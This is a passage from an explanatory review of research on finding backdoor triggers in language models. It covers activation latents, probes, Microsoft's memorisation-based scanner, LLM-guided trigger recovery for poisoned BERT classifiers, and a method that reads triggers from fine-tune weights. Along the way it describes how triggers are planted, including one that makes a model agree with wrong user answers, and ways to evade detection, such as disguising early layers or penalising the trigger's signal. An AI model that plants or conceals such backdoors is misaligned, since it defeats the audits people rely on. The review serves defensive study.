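Latents from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, had much more influence. In the best run for French, activating one latent made the model write French for 89% of ordinary English prompts, and deleting the selected latents reduced French output after the trigger from 82% to 3%. For German, deleting latents worked but activating them generally didn't, perhaps because less than 1% of Gaperon's training text was German.

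Antoun and colleagues also simulated an audit by training SAEs on text from which they had removed the triggers. In a middle layer, they still found latents that switched the model's output on ordinary prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. But these latents appear to control the output language in general, and the researchers didn't identify how the trigger reaches them. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits (2026)*, an earlier study of the same models, found that the triggers reuse the components that normally handle language.

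An auditor who searches for text that activates a "French" latent will probably find French text, which reveals nothing about a Latin trigger phrase. The auditor would need a latent that responds to the trigger itself. Antoun and colleagues found such latents by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, even in their simulated audit. A real auditor couldn't do that without already knowing the trigger.

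Activations can still help an auditor notice a trigger when somebody uses it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which probes almost perfectly detected that a planted behaviour was about to begin, even though they were trained on examples without the trigger. It cautions that the result may not hold for other model families or for triggers designed to evade a known probe. Such a probe also doesn't reveal the trigger phrase before somebody uses it.

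### Recovering the trigger from training data

Microsoft's scanner avoids the problem of finding a phrase one token at a time by trying to make the model reproduce its own training data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and Microsoft found that models with planted triggers memorise the examples that planted them especially well. The scanner works as follows:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format and collects the text that comes out.
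2. It looks for suspicious phrases in this text.
3. It tests how each phrase affects the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output much more predictable.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scanner can recover a trigger of several words in full if the model has memorised a training example. It needs no gradients and no description of the unwanted behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with planted triggers and raised no false alarms.

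Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers that always lead to the same output and may miss some other kinds. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model that reacts to obsessive enthusiasm for fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to the trigger. That text, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, wouldn't have set off the behaviour.

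That is a hard case for the scanner, because the trigger is a style of writing, with no fixed phrase to memorise. The test also used only one sampling setting, while Khilar reports that Microsoft's scanner tries 510. The test shows that a small random sample isn't enough for such triggers, but it doesn't evaluate the complete scanner.

A defender who has the training data doesn't need to extract it from the model. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, start from this position. Their models are text classifiers based on BERT, and 20% of the training examples contain a trigger and a false label. The defender has all the examples but doesn't know which ones are false. The method has four steps:

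1. Find the label that the trigger produces. Examples with a trigger tend to show unusually large changes in the classifier's confidence early in training, so the method picks the most common label among them.
2. Show a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, texts with that label and ask what pattern they might contain.
3. Have it insert the pattern into texts with other labels, run the classifier on them, and use the classifier's scores to improve the language model's instructions.
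4. Retrain the classifier on texts with the generated triggers and the correct labels.

In one example, the trigger was "cf", which the language model identified in a sentence containing "a compelling yarn cf". It later inserted "cf" into a film review, which reversed the classifier's scores for the two labels, from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0. A language model can suggest a whole phrase or writing style in the same way, so the search doesn't depend on improvements from changing single tokens.

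Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, retraining reduced the average success rate of the planted triggers from 93% to 14%, and accuracy on normal texts from 92% to 89%. In some cases, the method needed repeated revisions based on the classifier's feedback. On one dataset, where the trigger was a short sentence, the success rate after retraining was 8% with these revisions and 100% without them. Accuracy on normal texts fell most, from 91% to 70%, on film reviews with a grammatical pattern as the trigger.

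These figures measure how well retraining removes the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the generated trigger matched the planted one. An approximate trigger may be enough for retraining, but an auditor who wants to know what the attacker planted would need a closer match, and often wouldn't have the training data.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It requires the base model from which someone fine-tuned the suspect, along with about five harmless fine-tuned versions of the same base. The suspect's weights minus the base model's weights give the changes made by fine-tuning, written ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly these changes affect the token:

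σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the vector that represents the token at a given layer of the base model, and the bars stand for the length of the resulting vector. The method averages this value over several weight matrices.

Raw values are misleading because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the model is learning. The method therefore compares each value with the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) from the harmless versions:

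z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

In an invented example, "the" has a value of 12, and the harmless versions average 11.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so its z is 0.25. "Ledger" has a value of only 6, but the harmless versions average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 4 and it ranks much higher. The method ranks each token by its highest z across the early layers and returns the top one that consists of at least three letters.

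In the experiments, small models learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. After a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user instead. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", after which the models still answered correctly. The decoys prevent a method from succeeding just by noticing that some opening phrase was unusual. A result counts as correct only if the returned token is part of the real trigger:

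| How the trigger was planted | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| First six layers left unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| First six layers trained only on clean data, as a disguise | 10 of 12 |
| First 13 layers left unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| First 13 layers filled with unrelated changes | 0 of 16 |
| Training penalised the trigger's σ | 0 of 8 |

The 14 ordinary cases come from two models of about 360 million parameters and cover only six different phrases. Still, the method can find part of a multi-word trigger where EPO and GCG scored zero. It avoids the two-word problem because it scores each token separately and doesn't need the behaviour to appear.

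The misses in the second and third rows include the trigger "Pelican dossier:", for which the method returned "hawk" or "folder". "Pelican folder:" was one of the decoys. The last row is the most serious failure, because the planted behaviour worked perfectly and normal accuracy didn't drop. The real trigger ranked first in at least one part of each of these eight models, but other tokens had higher scores in other parts. A longer list of candidates would have included it, but might also have produced more false alarms.

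None of the models in these tests had more than about 500 million parameters, and Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose accuracy fell sharply as model size increased from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Finding the token also doesn't explain how the behaviour works. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

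The method returns "ledger" rather than "Quartz ledger:", so an auditor still has to guess the rest of the phrase. Once one word of a two-word trigger is in place, a search would get a useful signal from the other word. But blocking the trigger doesn't require the full phrase. In six models with different triggers, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the trigger's average success rate from 100% to 5%.
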